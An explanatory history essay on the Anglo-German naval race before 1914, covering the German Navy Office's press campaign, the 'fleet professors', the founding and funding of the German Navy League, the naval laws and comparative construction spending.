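# Navy leagues, shipbuilding firms and the domestic politics of naval races

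## What were the naval races before 1914, and who had a stake in them?

Between 1889 and 1914 the great powers competed in building warships, above all battleships, the largest and most heavily gunned ships of their day. Britain built first against France and Russia, and later against Germany, whose fleet went from one of the weakest of any European great power in the 1890s to the second largest in the world by 1914. In both Britain and Germany, naval officers, arms firms, shipyard towns, newspaper owners, politicians and members of patriotic societies called navy leagues stood to gain from the ships. Many of them believed that a nation's safety, wealth and rank depend on a large navy. This belief, and the politics that grew out of it, are called navalism. These groups clearly wanted more ships, but it is much harder to work out how many they actually added, which requires some knowledge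 of what each country built and who decided.

### From the Naval Defence Act to 1914

In 1889 Lord Salisbury's Conservative government passed the Naval Defence Act, which provided £21.5 million to build seventy ships in four and a half years. Forty-two were cruisers, and £10 million was for private builders. Salisbury told the House of Lords that Britain had held back as long as it dared while others armed "with feverish haste", according to the official record, Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill*. Hansard also records an opponent in the Commons replying that the fleet was already 30 to 40 per cent above that of the next naval power, and asking why the government wanted more. By December 1893 the Liberals were in office, and Lord George Hamilton, who had proposed the 1889 spending in the Commons, demanded "a considerable addition" to the navy at once, according to Hansard. Yearly spending on new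 ships and their guns then rose from about £3.9 million in 1893–94 to £8.7 million in 1896–97, as shown in the official series in Hansard (1911).

Germany spent £1.3 million in the second of those years. Its naval minister, Admiral Hollmann, kept asking the Reichstag, the elected house of the German parliament, for more, and the Reichstag kept cutting his requests until he resigned in 1897. His successor at the Imperial Naval Office (the Navy Office), Alfred von Tirpitz, obtained a naval law in 1898 that fixed the size of the fleet, including 19 battleships. A second law in June 1900 doubled the number of battleships to 38. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915) attributes the second law's success to German anger over the Boer War and the British seizure of German mail steamers off Africa. Hurd was a British naval writer working in wartime, so his judgments on German motives need discounting, but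 the documents and shipbuilding tables he reprints are useful. The law was amended in 1906, 1908 and 1912. The first amendment added six large cruisers. The second raised the rate of building to four large ships a year until 1911, after which it would fall to two. The third added three battleships and put far more of the fleet on a permanent war footing.

Meanwhile Britain had built a new kind of battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, which Portsmouth dockyard laid down in October 1905 and launched in February 1906. She ran on turbines and carried ten 12-inch guns, where the British battleships of the 1890s had carried four and many smaller ones. Ships of this fast, all-big-gun type, soon called dreadnoughts, made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had the most of those. Its lead in new battleships was also narrowing. An official answer in Hansard (1912) lists 27 British battleships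 completed to Germany's 14 between 1899 and 1905, and 18 to 14 from 1906 to July 1912, plus five British and three German dreadnought cruisers.

British planners still focused on France and Russia for much of this time. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dates the shift towards Germany to the years after 1906, and the open race to the German amendment of 1908 and the British naval scare of 1909. After that burst of public alarm, the British government ordered eight dreadnoughts in a single year. New taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909 showed that Britain could pay, while Germany found it increasingly hard to raise the revenue. Talks on limiting the fleets, including a visit to Berlin by the war minister Richard Haldane in February 1912, failed. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or building and Germany had 26. Bönker thinks the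 race was decided almost as soon as it started, and that it soured relations between the two countries without causing the decision for war. He also notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now give the German rivalry a smaller part in British planning than historians of Germany do. If they are right, Britain built some of the ships usually attributed to the German threat, or to agitation about it, for other reasons.

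### The two-power standard and the risk theory

The two-power standard was the British rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest navies combined. In 1889 Salisbury called it "a sort of general rule or maxim" and applied it to the numbers of armoured battleships he expected in 1894: 77 for Britain, 48 for France, 40 for Germany, 27 for Russia and 19 for Italy. Britain would have two more than France and Russia together, but 11 fewer than France and Germany. Salisbury dismissed the second combination as improbable and remarked that many of the French and German ships were small coast-defence vessels. The rule therefore left much to judgement about which powers to combine and which ships to count. It also tied the British total to foreign building, which gave anyone in Britain who wanted more ships a reason to publicise foreign programmes, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

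Tirpitz's "risk theory" assumed that Germany could not equal the Royal Navy. The memorandum attached to the law of 1900, which Hurd reprints in English, argues that the greatest naval power will not usually be able to bring its whole fleet against Germany. Even if it did, and won, a strong German fleet would do it so much damage that its "own position in the world would no longer be secured". A considerably smaller fleet could therefore deter an attack. Bönker gives the intended ratio as two German capital ships (battleships and large armoured cruisers) to three British, and adds that Tirpitz also wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal. The theory depended on Britain having to keep ships around the world to face other enemies. But Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904–05, Britain settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907,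 and the Admiralty brought its best squadrons home. The theory also assumed that Britain would not respond by building faster, but it did so after 1909.

### How each parliament voted ships

In Britain the money came from the naval estimates, the yearly budget that the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) put before the Commons. Salisbury, describing the traditional system with some irritation, said the Treasury estimated how much of a ship the yards would build in the year. If the Admiralty spent less, it returned the difference, and if it spent more, it had to ask for a supplementary estimate. He said a new First Lord or Chancellor might then stretch or shrink a half-built ship to save money or because there was a panic. The Act of 1889 was a deliberate exception. It took £10 million from the government's general account over seven years and, as Hansard records, £11.5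 million from the yearly votes over five, and no later minister could alter the plan without a new Act. Opponents objected to binding Parliament in this way, and later governments went back to yearly programmes.

The Commons voted sums of money but had little control over the ships themselves. In March 1911 Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral with a seat in the House, asked why members no longer learned what a ship would cost before the Admiralty started building it. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord, replied that the existing practice was "most in the public interest", according to Hansard (1911). The Admiralty and the cabinet decided each winter how many ships to ask for.

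The Reichstag had voted ships year by year too, until Tirpitz's first navy law in 1898 set how many ships of each class the navy should have and at what age it should replace them. The deputies still passed a naval budget every year, but they could not strike out a ship the law required without first repealing the law. Tirpitz defended this partly by arguing that firms would not invest in slipways, armour mills and gun shops that had no other use unless they could count on steady orders. The law fixed the number of ships but not their size, design or cost, so the Navy Office could legally replace a coast-defence ship of 4,000 tons with a dreadnought of 25,000.

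Campaigners for more ships therefore had different opportunities in Britain and Germany. In Britain they could try to influence the next naval estimates and, if they failed, try again a year later. In Germany their chance came when the Navy Office was drafting a navy law or an amendment. Otherwise, construction continued by default, and opponents needed a majority to stop it.

### What the two countries spent

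Winston Churchill, who became First Lord in 1911, compiled figures for spending on new construction in a cabinet memorandum of January 1914. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis reproduce them in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*. Their German column adds up to £73.9 million, not the printed total of £74.6 million. The 1907–08 entry, printed as 5,190 (in thousands of pounds), should be 5,910, the figure McKenna twice gave the Commons in 1911. This correction brings the German total to about £74.7 million. The table also lists the number of dreadnoughts in each year's programme. These counts come from Hurd and leave out ships that the British colonies and dominions paid for.

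| Financial year | Britain, £m | Germany, £m | British dreadnoughts | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 (money voted) | 16.1 | 11.0 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 101.1 | 74.7 | 35 | 26 |

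Over the eight years Britain outspent Germany by about 35 per cent, but the margin varied widely. German spending reached 91 per cent of the British figure in 1908–09 and was back to 68 per cent by 1913–14. The German orders follow the schedule of the 1908 amendment quite closely, at four a year and then fewer. The British orders jump from two to eight from one year to the next, and most of the cost appears a year later, since a battleship took two years or more to build and pay for. If domestic pressure affected the British programme at all, it most likely contributed to that jump.

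Such figures need care, because people at the time chose among them. McKenna told the Commons in March 1911 that spending on new construction had risen by 16 per cent in Britain since 1904–05 and by 166 per cent in Germany. His British figures left out guns and his German ones included them, but this matters much less than his choice of first year. 1904–05 had been the most expensive year for the British up to then. Measured from 1908–09, British spending (guns included) rose by 73 per cent in two years and German spending by 46 per cent. Money voted could also differ from money spent. The Admiralty first estimated £17.6 million for 1911–12, but the revised estimate in Hansard (1912) comes to £15.1 million. In February 1914 Churchill pointed to the ships added by the 1912 amendment and said that there had been "no retardation or reduction" in German construction (Hansard 1914), although German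 funding for construction had fallen slightly since 1911–12.

### Who had a stake

The navy ministries (the Admiralty in London and the Navy Office in Berlin) planned and bought the ships, and a larger fleet meant larger budgets and more commands for their officers. Navy leagues sought public support for larger fleets. The German league was founded in 1898 and, according to Hurd, its first money came mainly from the Krupp family. Newspapers attracted readers with stories about launches, fleet reviews and naval scares. In Germany, iron, steel and shipbuilding interests owned some of the newspapers, which Socialists called the "armour-plate press".

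Krupp of Essen was, according to Hurd, the German navy's sole supplier of guns and armour. The British Admiralty got its heavy guns from the state's Royal Ordnance Factories, which also supplied the army, and from two private firms, Armstrong Whitworth and Vickers. British officials called such private contractors "the trade". In 1905 three steel and shipbuilding companies set up the Coventry Ordnance Works to break into the heavy-gun business. Shipyards and their workers, both state and private, depended on new ships for work, and Salisbury admitted in 1889 that the old way of budgeting had sometimes meant discharging men and sometimes taking on extra ones. Political parties used the navy against each other, as Hamilton did in 1893, or bargained over it, as the Catholic Centre Party did in 1900 when it made Tirpitz drop several cruisers in return for its votes.

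### A test of influence

All these people could gain from a naval programme without having caused it. An interest kept a programme going only if it changed at least one of four things, compared with what the government would have done anyway:

1. whether the programme started at all, as the German one did in 1898;
2. how large it was, for instance four British dreadnoughts or eight in 1909–10;
3. when the navy ordered the ships, since bringing an order forward by a year is a real effect even if the final number stays the same;
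4. how long the programme lasted before somebody cut it or let it run out.

Suppose a cabinet decides in January, on its admirals' advice, to order four battleships, and keeps the decision secret. In February a shipbuilder who knows nothing of this pays for a newspaper campaign demanding four. In March the government announces the order, and the shipbuilder wins the contract for one of the ships and makes a £100,000 profit. His campaign did not enlarge the navy, because the cabinet had already decided on four. If the cabinet had settled on two in January and gone up to four in March, his campaign may have been responsible for some of the increase, after subtracting whatever ministers would have added for other reasons, such as fresh news of foreign building.

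The comparison is easiest where a written plan predates the pressure. The German schedule of 1908 is a good case because it already provided for a drop to two large ships a year, so the three battleships added in 1912 are what need explaining. Elsewhere the comparison is harder, because ministers who expect a campaign may ask for more ships from the outset, and their plan then already reflects the pressure.

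Interest groups can also succeed by preventing cuts, which a table of ships would not show. Bönker makes this kind of claim when he writes that naval-industrial complexes, lasting networks of naval officials and private contractors with a shared interest in naval spending, helped make the build-up non-negotiable in both countries. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis find such a network in Britain, where naval officers joined company boards and private firms received a growing share of orders after 1909. This is good evidence of who gained and how close they were to the Admiralty. To show that they prolonged the race, one would also need evidence that a government wanted fewer ships but gave way to their pressure.

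A further difficulty is that a government may arrange the pressure on itself. Hurd believed that the German Navy League demanded what the government "wants to be asked for". If he was right, much of the league's agitation was the government's own doing and cannot be counted as an outside force in the test.

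## How did the German Navy Office win support for a battle fleet?

When Kaiser Wilhelm II put Tirpitz in charge of the Navy Office in 1897, one obstacle to winning support was the emperor's own reputation. He had asked for ships so often, and with so little explanation, that many Germans thought the fleet was his hobby. That August his friend Philipp zu Eulenburg, the ambassador in Vienna, warned him that people saw the coming navy bill as a way of indulging his "sport", and advised him to stay in the background and let the experts argue for it. Wilhelm agreed, replying that Tirpitz had built up a large bureau to supply 1,000 to 1,500 newspapers and journals with naval material, and that professors in the big university towns were glad to help. He said he would use his own mouth only for eating, drinking and smoking. Rojek quotes both letters in *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*.

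The organised campaign for the particular fleet Tirpitz wanted began in a government department, the Navy Office, which ran it through a bureau called the News Office. Before 1897 the Navy Office and the navy's High Command had each run some publicity, with little success. The News Office used patriotic societies that were already active, such as the Colonial Society and the Pan-German League. The German Navy League was founded only after the first naval law had passed, so it cannot have pushed the government into that law.

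### Inside the News Office

August von Heeringen, a naval officer, headed the office. On 24 September 1900, three months after the second naval law, he wrote an internal memorandum on what the office had done and should do next. It is available in English as *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion* (1900). He was writing for his superiors and hinting that he needed more staff and money, so he had some reason to make the results look good.

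The office was most active in the months before the two Reichstag votes. Heeringen describes two periods of heightened and at times polemical activity, from the summer of 1897 to the spring of 1898 and from the autumn of 1899 to the spring of 1900. Between them, the tone was calmer and more educational, and the office started *Nauticus*, a yearbook of articles and statistics on German maritime interests. Historians still take figures on shipyard employment from the yearbook.

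Heeringen sent the daily press short official news through Wolff's telegraph office, the German news agency, and longer, less official pieces through syndicated services that supplied newspapers with ready-made copy. He wanted articles to be captivating and no longer than a column and a half. He also wanted to give illustrated magazines free photographs that they could not easily get elsewhere, so that they would come to depend on the office. He took from advertising the general principle that people take in a message only if they see it repeatedly.

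Lectures with slides had gone very well the previous winter, and he proposed offering pictures and talks to local groups before they asked. He suggested wall maps, postcards and cheap illustrated booklets for schools and public libraries. He hoped a popular author could be persuaded to write naval stories for young readers, and thought a sensational novel or play would work for adults, although he regretted that modern German history offered so little suitable material.

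The office also tried to keep unwelcome opinions out of print. According to Rojek, officers who wanted to publish on naval matters needed the News Office's approval first, because a public argument between experts would have confused readers about which fleet Germany needed. Heeringen reported that civilians now regarded battleships as the natural basis of a fleet and that scattered challenges to this view, some by experts, had failed. By then the office often had to restrain its supporters from making rash statements more than it had to stir them up.

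### The fleet professors

Heeringen put most faith in scholars, and he found that recruiting worked best through personal acquaintance. In late July 1897 he visited Gustav Schmoller, a Berlin economist and one of Germany's best-known social reformers. Schmoller already knew Tirpitz and agreed at once, as his letters show (Grimmer-Solem, 2003, *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair*). By Schmoller's account, Heeringen told him that the next few budget votes mattered less than a permanent change in public opinion, because the fleet would take a generation to build.

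Schmoller then wrote to Lujo Brentano in Munich, a liberal free trader and an admirer of England. Brentano agreed too, for his own reasons. He argued that Germany had become an industrial country whose workers' wages depended on exports, and that American tariffs and a possible British imperial customs union now threatened those exports. He thought a larger fleet might help open markets in Asia and South America. Tirpitz's letter of thanks to Schmoller made a similar economic case. Other academics joined them, and people called them the "fleet professors".

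Schmoller and his colleagues declined to join the new Navy League in 1898 because industrialists dominated its board. In November 1899 they founded the Free Union for Naval Lectures. Schmoller toured Germany that winter, speaking in cities including Berlin, Strasbourg and Hanover. He told audiences that the German population would reach 104 million by 1965 and that a country that had to import its food needed colonies and a navy. The professors also forced changes in the league's board, including the departure of its secretary, Victor Schweinburg. The Free Union disbanded once they had won these changes.

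Grimmer-Solem rejects the view of some historians that these professors were tools of the government or of heavy industry. The evidence for his position is good in Schmoller's case. Schmoller needed no persuading, his arguments followed from his earlier work on Prussian economic policy, and he placed his own student, Ernst Levy von Halle, in charge of the News Office's research and publications. This does not settle the matter for every professor. Heeringen wrote that the recipients of his mailings would be influenced "without always being aware of it", and he wanted the Kaiser to reward helpful scholars with occasional honours. He was looking for people who already agreed with him, and hoped to steer them afterwards. They were valuable partly because the public thought they were independent, which they largely were.

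### What Heeringen conceded

Heeringen's admissions of failure in the memorandum deserve more trust than his claims of success, because he had no motive to invent failures. He wrote that the masses had "not yet been seized" by the idea of the navy. The winter campaign of 1899–1900 had got some of them to consider the question, and he thought opposition had weakened among some workers, though not among committed Social Democrats.

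The larger Berlin newspapers had hired their own naval writers and were sometimes "recalcitrant" about printing what the office sent them. He therefore wanted to turn to small provincial papers, but admitted that the office had hardly any experience with them. Most had used its services only once, after asking for something specific. This casts doubt on the figure of 1,000 to 1,500 papers that the Kaiser gave when the bureau was only weeks old, which was probably the number on a distribution list or a hoped-for total.

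Farming interests had become more hostile. The office's best argument had been that German industry and trade needed protection at sea, which appealed to merchants, manufacturers and some workers. But landowners and farmers, who wanted tariffs on imported grain, took it as a case for the industrial economy that was displacing them. Heeringen saw that he could not easily drop the argument, since he would lose the left-leaning readers he was trying to win. But he also acknowledged that the agrarian camp had always been crucial to passing government bills.

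He also worried about the Navy League. He credited most of its achievements to his own office and feared that it would use them to act independently, as it did a few years later. His remedy was to influence its leaders personally.

### The law of 1898

In a memorandum of June 1897, Tirpitz proposed to spend 408 million marks (about £20 million) between 1898 and 1905. That was slightly less than Britain had voted in 1889 for a much shorter period. Weir (1982), in *The Origins of German Seapower*, calculates that Tirpitz had lowered the projected construction costs by 15 per cent while giving the navy a consistent plan for the first time. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Rojek quotes, thought the bill's shrewd, matter-of-fact presentation had embarrassed its opponents, and that its unexpectedly small demands had embarrassed them almost as much.

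Tirpitz visited the German princes and courted Bismarck, the retired chancellor. Bismarck would have preferred more cruisers but wrote that he would have voted for the bill. In the Reichstag, Tirpitz handed out tables that made the structure of the fleet easy to grasp, and he and his staff answered deputies' questions and cultivated them in private. During the Christmas recess, on 13 January 1898, the Central Association of German Industrialists and the Hamburg shipowner Adolf Woermann held a meeting in support of the bill at the Kaiserhof hotel in Berlin. Weir counts 251 individuals and groups there, including 78 presidents of chambers of commerce.

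The bill still needed the Catholic Centre Party, which had helped to cut Hollmann's requests. Its leader, Ernst Lieber, saw a chance to make the Centre a national party and the arbiter of the Reichstag, and to win more freedom for the Catholic Church. He also wanted tight limits on spending, but Weir finds that Tirpitz avoided these without losing Lieber's support. The committee did shorten the building period, setting the end of the financial year 1903 as the deadline. This committed the Reichstag for less time, but the yards would also get the orders sooner.

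On 24 March the Reichstag voted 212 to 139 for section 1 of the bill, which fixed the size of the fleet. Section 1 would have failed if 37 of the 212 had voted the other way. Histories usually give these figures as the vote on the bill, but the Reichstag's own index, which the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek has published online as *Marine*, lists them under section 1. On 26 March the deputies voted 193 to 118 for section 2, which fixed the ages at which ships were to be replaced. The third reading followed on 28 March, and the law is dated 10 April. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, most of the Centre voted with the Conservatives and the National Liberals.

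### The law of 1900

Less than two years later Tirpitz asked for a fleet twice as large. The draft, which appeared on 27 January in the Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle* (1900), added a flagship, two squadrons of eight battleships each and two reserve battleships, nineteen in all. It also abolished the two divisions of small coastal ironclads and provided for more cruisers.

By February 1900 Germany had quarrelled with Britain and the United States over Samoa, the Boer War had started, and British cruisers had stopped three German mail steamers off Africa, suspecting them of carrying supplies to the Boers. Britain apologised, but the German public was furious. On 8 February Tirpitz told the Reichstag that the events of the past two years had made the need for a stronger fleet obvious to every section of the country, according to the Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle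 vor dem Reichstag* (1900).

British cruisers stopped the mail steamers around New Year 1900, weeks before the text of the bill was in print. This helped him, but it did not prompt the bill. The News Office had already stepped up its campaign in the autumn of 1899, and the professors had founded their lecture society in November. Anger at Britain did not decide which ships the deputies approved, either. When the bill came back for its second reading on 6 June, the committee had accepted the doubled battle fleet but struck out the extra ships for overseas service, as the Karlsruher Zeitung reported. Those ships could have escorted mail steamers off Africa.

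The Centre was again decisive. It held 102 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag elected in June 1898, according to Electoral Geography's *Germany. Legislative Election 1898*. The two conservative parties and the National Liberals together held 125, far short of a majority. The bill passed its third reading by 201 votes to 103, according to a cable from Berlin in the Hawke's Bay Herald's *German Navy* (1900). If fifty deputies, about half of the Centre, had changed sides, the bill would have failed.

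The Centre could point to the dropping of the overseas ships and to section 6 of the new law, which stopped the government from raising indirect taxes to cover the cost. These taxes fell hardest on poorer voters. But Tirpitz had only postponed the overseas ships. In September Heeringen noted "expansion of the foreign fleet" as the theme of the next campaign, and in 1906 the Reichstag approved six more large cruisers, five of them for overseas service.

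### How replacement ages locked in spending

Both laws required each battleship to be replaced after 25 years. The Reichstag index calls this rule the *Aeternat*, from the Latin for "eternal". Army strength, by contrast, came up for renewal every few years.

In 1908 the Reichstag reduced the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20. The *Brandenburg*, for example, which Weir dates to 1890, became due for replacement in 1910 instead of 1915. Over a century, filling her place in the fleet would take five new ships instead of four.

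For the whole fleet, too, the number of orders a year in the long run equals the number of ships divided by their service life. The law of 1900 provided for 38 battleships, so replacing them took about 1.5 orders a year with a service life of 25 years and 1.9 with one of 20. The 20 large cruisers allowed after 1906 already had a service life of 20 years and added one more order a year. The amendment therefore raised the permanent rate from about 2.5 large ships a year to 2.9, close to the three a year that Tirpitz wanted. It also made any battleship begun between 1884 and 1888 immediately due for replacement, and this backlog helped to justify the four ships a year that Germany ordered from 1908 to 1911.

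The bill of 1908 altered only section 2 of the law of 1900, and the Reichstag passed it exactly as drafted, as the index entry in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Flotte, Flottengesetz* records. The official size of the fleet stayed the same, but the deputies understood that it would cost more. They also passed a resolution asking the chancellor to raise the share of the fleet's value charged to the ordinary budget from 6 per cent, to match the ships' shorter lives.

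*The Nationalist Fleet* (Park 2015) repeats the Kaiser's later boast that Tirpitz had "absolutely fooled" the Reichstag over the first law. This is hard to reconcile with the debates. The index to the first reading, in December 1897, lists fifteen references to the binding of the Reichstag's budget rights, more than to any other subject, and three to the Navy Office's press bureau. In the second reading, budget rights again have fifteen references, and the views of Ludwig Windthorst, the Centre's late leader, on those rights have ten more. The deputies knew that the law would restrict their control of the budget, but they may not have foreseen how much bigger the replacement ships would be, or that a later Reichstag would shorten the ships' service lives.

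The law also bound the Reichstag less tightly than the Kaiser implied. Both sections left the actual sums to the yearly budget, and Heeringen expected to need fresh publicity during budget debates because the Reichstag still decided how many ships to start each year. After 1908 deputies repeatedly suggested building more slowly. They had the legal power to do so, but anyone who wanted fewer ships now had to explain why Germany should fall behind its own law. Rojek describes the arrangement as a moral commitment on both sides, with Tirpitz promising in return not to make sudden new demands on the Reichstag.

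### How much did the publicity contribute?

The Centre's votes decided both laws. Its supporters were Catholic and often rural, the people the News Office reached least. In 1897 Brentano complained to Schmoller that the southern Centre was an obstacle to any such plans. Three years later Heeringen was still hoping to recruit Catholic professors and had barely started on the provincial press. Centre deputies are therefore unlikely to have switched because their voters had become enthusiastic about the fleet. Lieber's ambitions, Tirpitz's modest first request and the concessions of 1900 explain their votes better.

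Publicity may still have helped by making deputies fear an election. The government could dissolve the Reichstag and campaign on the fleet, and Heeringen thought the issue's power to unite people "would not have been insignificant" if it had. But he added that the effect was weaker than he had hoped, because a meat inspection bill and a censorship bill were dividing the public at the same time. The threat of an election may have made Lieber and his colleagues more willing to bargain, but the government did not dissolve the Reichstag, so the threat was never tested.

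Some evidence also suggests that the first bill needed less help than it got. Shortly before the vote in March 1898, the Social Democratic leader, August Bebel, warned that Britain would crush the German fleet even if every ship in the law were finished. Deputies responded with prolonged laughter. According to Weir, the historian Jonathan Steinberg wondered whether Tirpitz's cautious tactics had been necessary at all. But the laughter is weak evidence of the Centre's views, and a majority that liked the idea of a fleet might still have refused to fix its size by law.

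There is a stronger case that publicity helped pass the law of 1900. Tirpitz was doubling a programme that he had called sufficient two years earlier, and his critics could reasonably have accused him of breaking his word. The lectures, articles and business support gave the parties that already favoured the fleet a respectable reason to back the increase, and the seizure of the mail steamers made it look urgent. Without them he might have had to wait, or perhaps to accept fewer ships. That would count as influence under the test set out earlier, although nobody can measure how much.

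The News Office probably had its clearest effect on the choice of ships. In 1897 there was a serious case for cruisers. Hollmann had favoured them, Bismarck still preferred them, and they suited the argument about overseas trade at least as well as battleships did. But the office controlled what officers published and supplied the press with its own experts, so deputies had few professional critics to quote. Tirpitz continued to police what officers wrote, and later had an officer named Galster censured for urging faster work on submarines, because Tirpitz thought this would threaten the primacy of the battleship.

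## Did the German Navy League lead the government or follow it?

In January 1896 August von Heeringen, who later ran the News Office, suggested in the margin of a memorandum by Tirpitz that the navy set up associations all over Germany to campaign for a bigger fleet, with the Navy Office secretly directing them. By August 1897 he wanted heavy industry and the merchants of the Hanseatic ports to appear as the founders. Wolbring (2000), in *Krupp und die Öffentlichkeit im 19. Jahrhundert*, traces the German Navy League (Deutscher Flottenverein) back to this plan. But by January 1908 the Kaiser's brother was threatening to resign as the league's patron unless its members removed their leader.

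Historians disagree about whether the German Navy League led the government or followed it. Eckart Kehr, writing in 1930, and later Hans-Ulrich Wehler saw the league as a tool with which the government and heavy industry managed opinion from above. Geoff Eley, whose article *Reshaping the Right* (1978) lists the many scholars who followed Kehr, came to see it as a movement of middle-class nationalists who thought they understood the nation's interests better than its ministers did. Diziol (2015), in *Deutsche, werdet Mitglieder des Vaterlandes!*, studied what ordinary members got out of the local branches. Hering (2015), in the book's foreword, *Vorwort des Herausgebers*, calls it the first comprehensive study of the league from its founding to its end in 1934.

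### Who founded the league, and who paid

In the autumn of 1897 Tirpitz approached the Central Association of German Industrialists and wrote personally to Friedrich Alfred Krupp, the owner of the Essen firm. Krupp agreed to help if his name stayed out of it, since any indiscretion would spoil the effect. He sent Tirpitz to Victor Schweinburg, a journalist who worked for the Central Association and was close to the Prussian finance minister, Johannes von Miquel. Schweinburg was holding preparatory talks by early October and did most of the organising. From Capri, Krupp recruited members and persuaded Prince Wilhelm of Wied, who presided over the Prussian upper house, to become the league's president.

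Fifty-one men attended the founding meeting in Berlin on 30 April 1898, including the shipowner Adolf Woermann and the head of the Norddeutscher Lloyd shipping line. But industrialists dominated, though Krupp himself stayed away. Schweinburg became secretary, and his deputy, the retired naval officer Hermann Gercke, acted as the Navy Office's contact. Prince Heinrich, the Kaiser's brother, agreed to be patron, which helped the league present itself as a national body above the parties.

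Wolbring finds that Krupp paid a subscription of 2,000 marks a year, which he asked Schweinburg to keep secret, and a further 20,000 marks in 1898, together about £1,100. According to German History in Documents and Images, the government also helped to fund the league. Accounts that name Tirpitz as the founder and accounts that name Krupp are both partly right, because the idea came from the Navy Office, while Schweinburg built the organisation and industrialists supplied much of the early money and most of the founding committee. But Heeringen had wanted the league to look like an industrialists' project, so the committee's membership is weak evidence of who was in charge.

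Johann Stroschein, a Berlin chemical manufacturer, had been planning his own naval association and asked the Navy Office for support in January 1898. His backers included pharmacists, doctors, merchants, teachers and the historian Hans Delbrück. Tirpitz thought Stroschein was a crank, but the Navy Office did not want two competing leagues, and a newspaper editor arranged a seat for Stroschein on the new league's board.

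According to Diziol's summary, Eley sees the league's founding as an attempt by the political and business establishment to forestall a popular association that would be hard to control. This describes the handling of Stroschein well, but it cannot explain where the league came from, because Heeringen had made his suggestion two years before Stroschein wrote, and Schweinburg was at work by October 1897. Stroschein matters instead because he and his backers wanted a fleet with no prompting from Krupp and probably little from the Navy Office.

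### The fall of Schweinburg

Schweinburg wanted to keep some people out of the league. He and Krupp hoped that the fleet would make the Kaiser more popular and unite industrialists and landowners behind the government. In the summer of 1898 Delbrück offered to bring in the Berlin professors if each of their three political groups, one of them left-liberal, received a seat on the executive committee. The committee offered Delbrück a seat but refused to admit the left liberals, and the professors stayed out. Stroschein, who believed he had been promised the post of deputy secretary, resigned in December, angry that it had gone to Gercke.

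Tirpitz put up with this until October 1899, when the Kaiser declared in Hamburg that Germany bitterly needed a strong fleet. The campaign for the second naval law had begun earlier than Tirpitz intended, and he now needed left-liberal support and as much sympathy from workers as he could get. On 12 November the Berlin newspaper *Tägliche Rundschau* printed a letter from Stroschein complaining that Schweinburg kept crediting the league to thirty gentlemen, mostly from big industry and high finance. Two days later *Germania*, the Centre Party's newspaper, pointed to Krupp's guns and shipyard and accused the league of hiding "naked business patriotism" behind its cheering for the fleet. It also attacked Schweinburg for his Jewish descent.

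Krupp had tried hard to avoid this kind of publicity. He defended Schweinburg and at first hoped Tirpitz would do the same, but Tirpitz was encouraging the press campaign. Tirpitz had asked the Berlin police about rumours that Schweinburg was a foreign agent. They replied that they knew of nothing worse than a brawl, but he kept pressing for Schweinburg's removal. Schweinburg resigned on 2 December, and Gercke later admitted that the Navy Office had taken part in the intrigue. In January 1900 Krupp stopped his payments and persuaded other industrialists to stop theirs.

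The government and heavy industry wanted different things from the league, and when they fell out, the navy's most important supplier lost. The episode therefore counts against treating the two as a single force directing the league from above, but it is good evidence that the Navy Office was in control. The Office's file of correspondence with the league begins on 20 December 1899, less than three weeks after Schweinburg left. Wolbring also notes that the league's critics were far more upset by its links with industry than by those with the state. She suggests that many Germans still regarded officials as guardians of the common good and businessmen as representatives of private interests.

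The professors soon joined, and in the first months of 1900 the league put on more than 3,000 lectures and gave away over seven million books and pamphlets. Ellerbrock and Giese (2022), in *König Wilhelm II. und der Deutsche Flottenverein*, describe a naval exhibition that filled eighteen railway wagons and drew 420,000 visitors in six cities. In Stuttgart, special trains brought schoolchildren to see it. The city considered the league political and refused to let it use the trade hall, so the King of Württemberg lent a building instead. The exhibition's organiser, Carl Busley, was the chief representative of the Schichau company, which built torpedo boats. Arms manufacturers evidently kept a less conspicuous place in the league after Krupp had left.

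In 1900 the Navy League followed the government. It campaigned for Tirpitz's bill, which became the second naval law, but could not save the ships for overseas service that the Reichstag committee removed. The league's yearbook later claimed much of the credit for the law, but the league had reason to exaggerate, and by Heeringen's account the News Office was also unusually active in those months.

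### What a million members meant

The league counted about 78,000 members in 1898 and 247,000 in 1899, but only 14,000 and 94,000 of them, respectively, had joined as individuals. The league also counted everyone who belonged to a club or association that had joined as a corporate member.

Navy League membership in 1914 is usually given as either about 330,000, the number of people who had joined individually, or 1.1 million, which includes some 770,000 members of affiliated bodies. A man in an affiliated veterans' club could become a League member without taking any action, and he might be counted twice if he also joined individually. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to enthusiasm. It is still far larger than the pre-war membership of the Pan-German League, about 20,000 by Eley's count, or the Colonial Society, about 40,000.

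Individual members met in local branches, which the league grouped by state or province. There were branches in Konstanz, near the Swiss border, and among Germans in Valparaíso. Members could read a monthly magazine, *Die Flotte*, attend lectures and film shows, travel in groups to the coast to see the ships, and earn badges and medals. One of Diziol's chapter headings quotes a remark that farmers especially set enormous value on decorations. The league also had patrons from princely families, of whom Bernd Ellerbrock, the journalist Giese interviewed, counts 53. It relied on both subscriptions and donations. A 1902 postcard with a portrait of Prince Heinrich, now in the German Historical Museum, carries a handwritten request for a donation.

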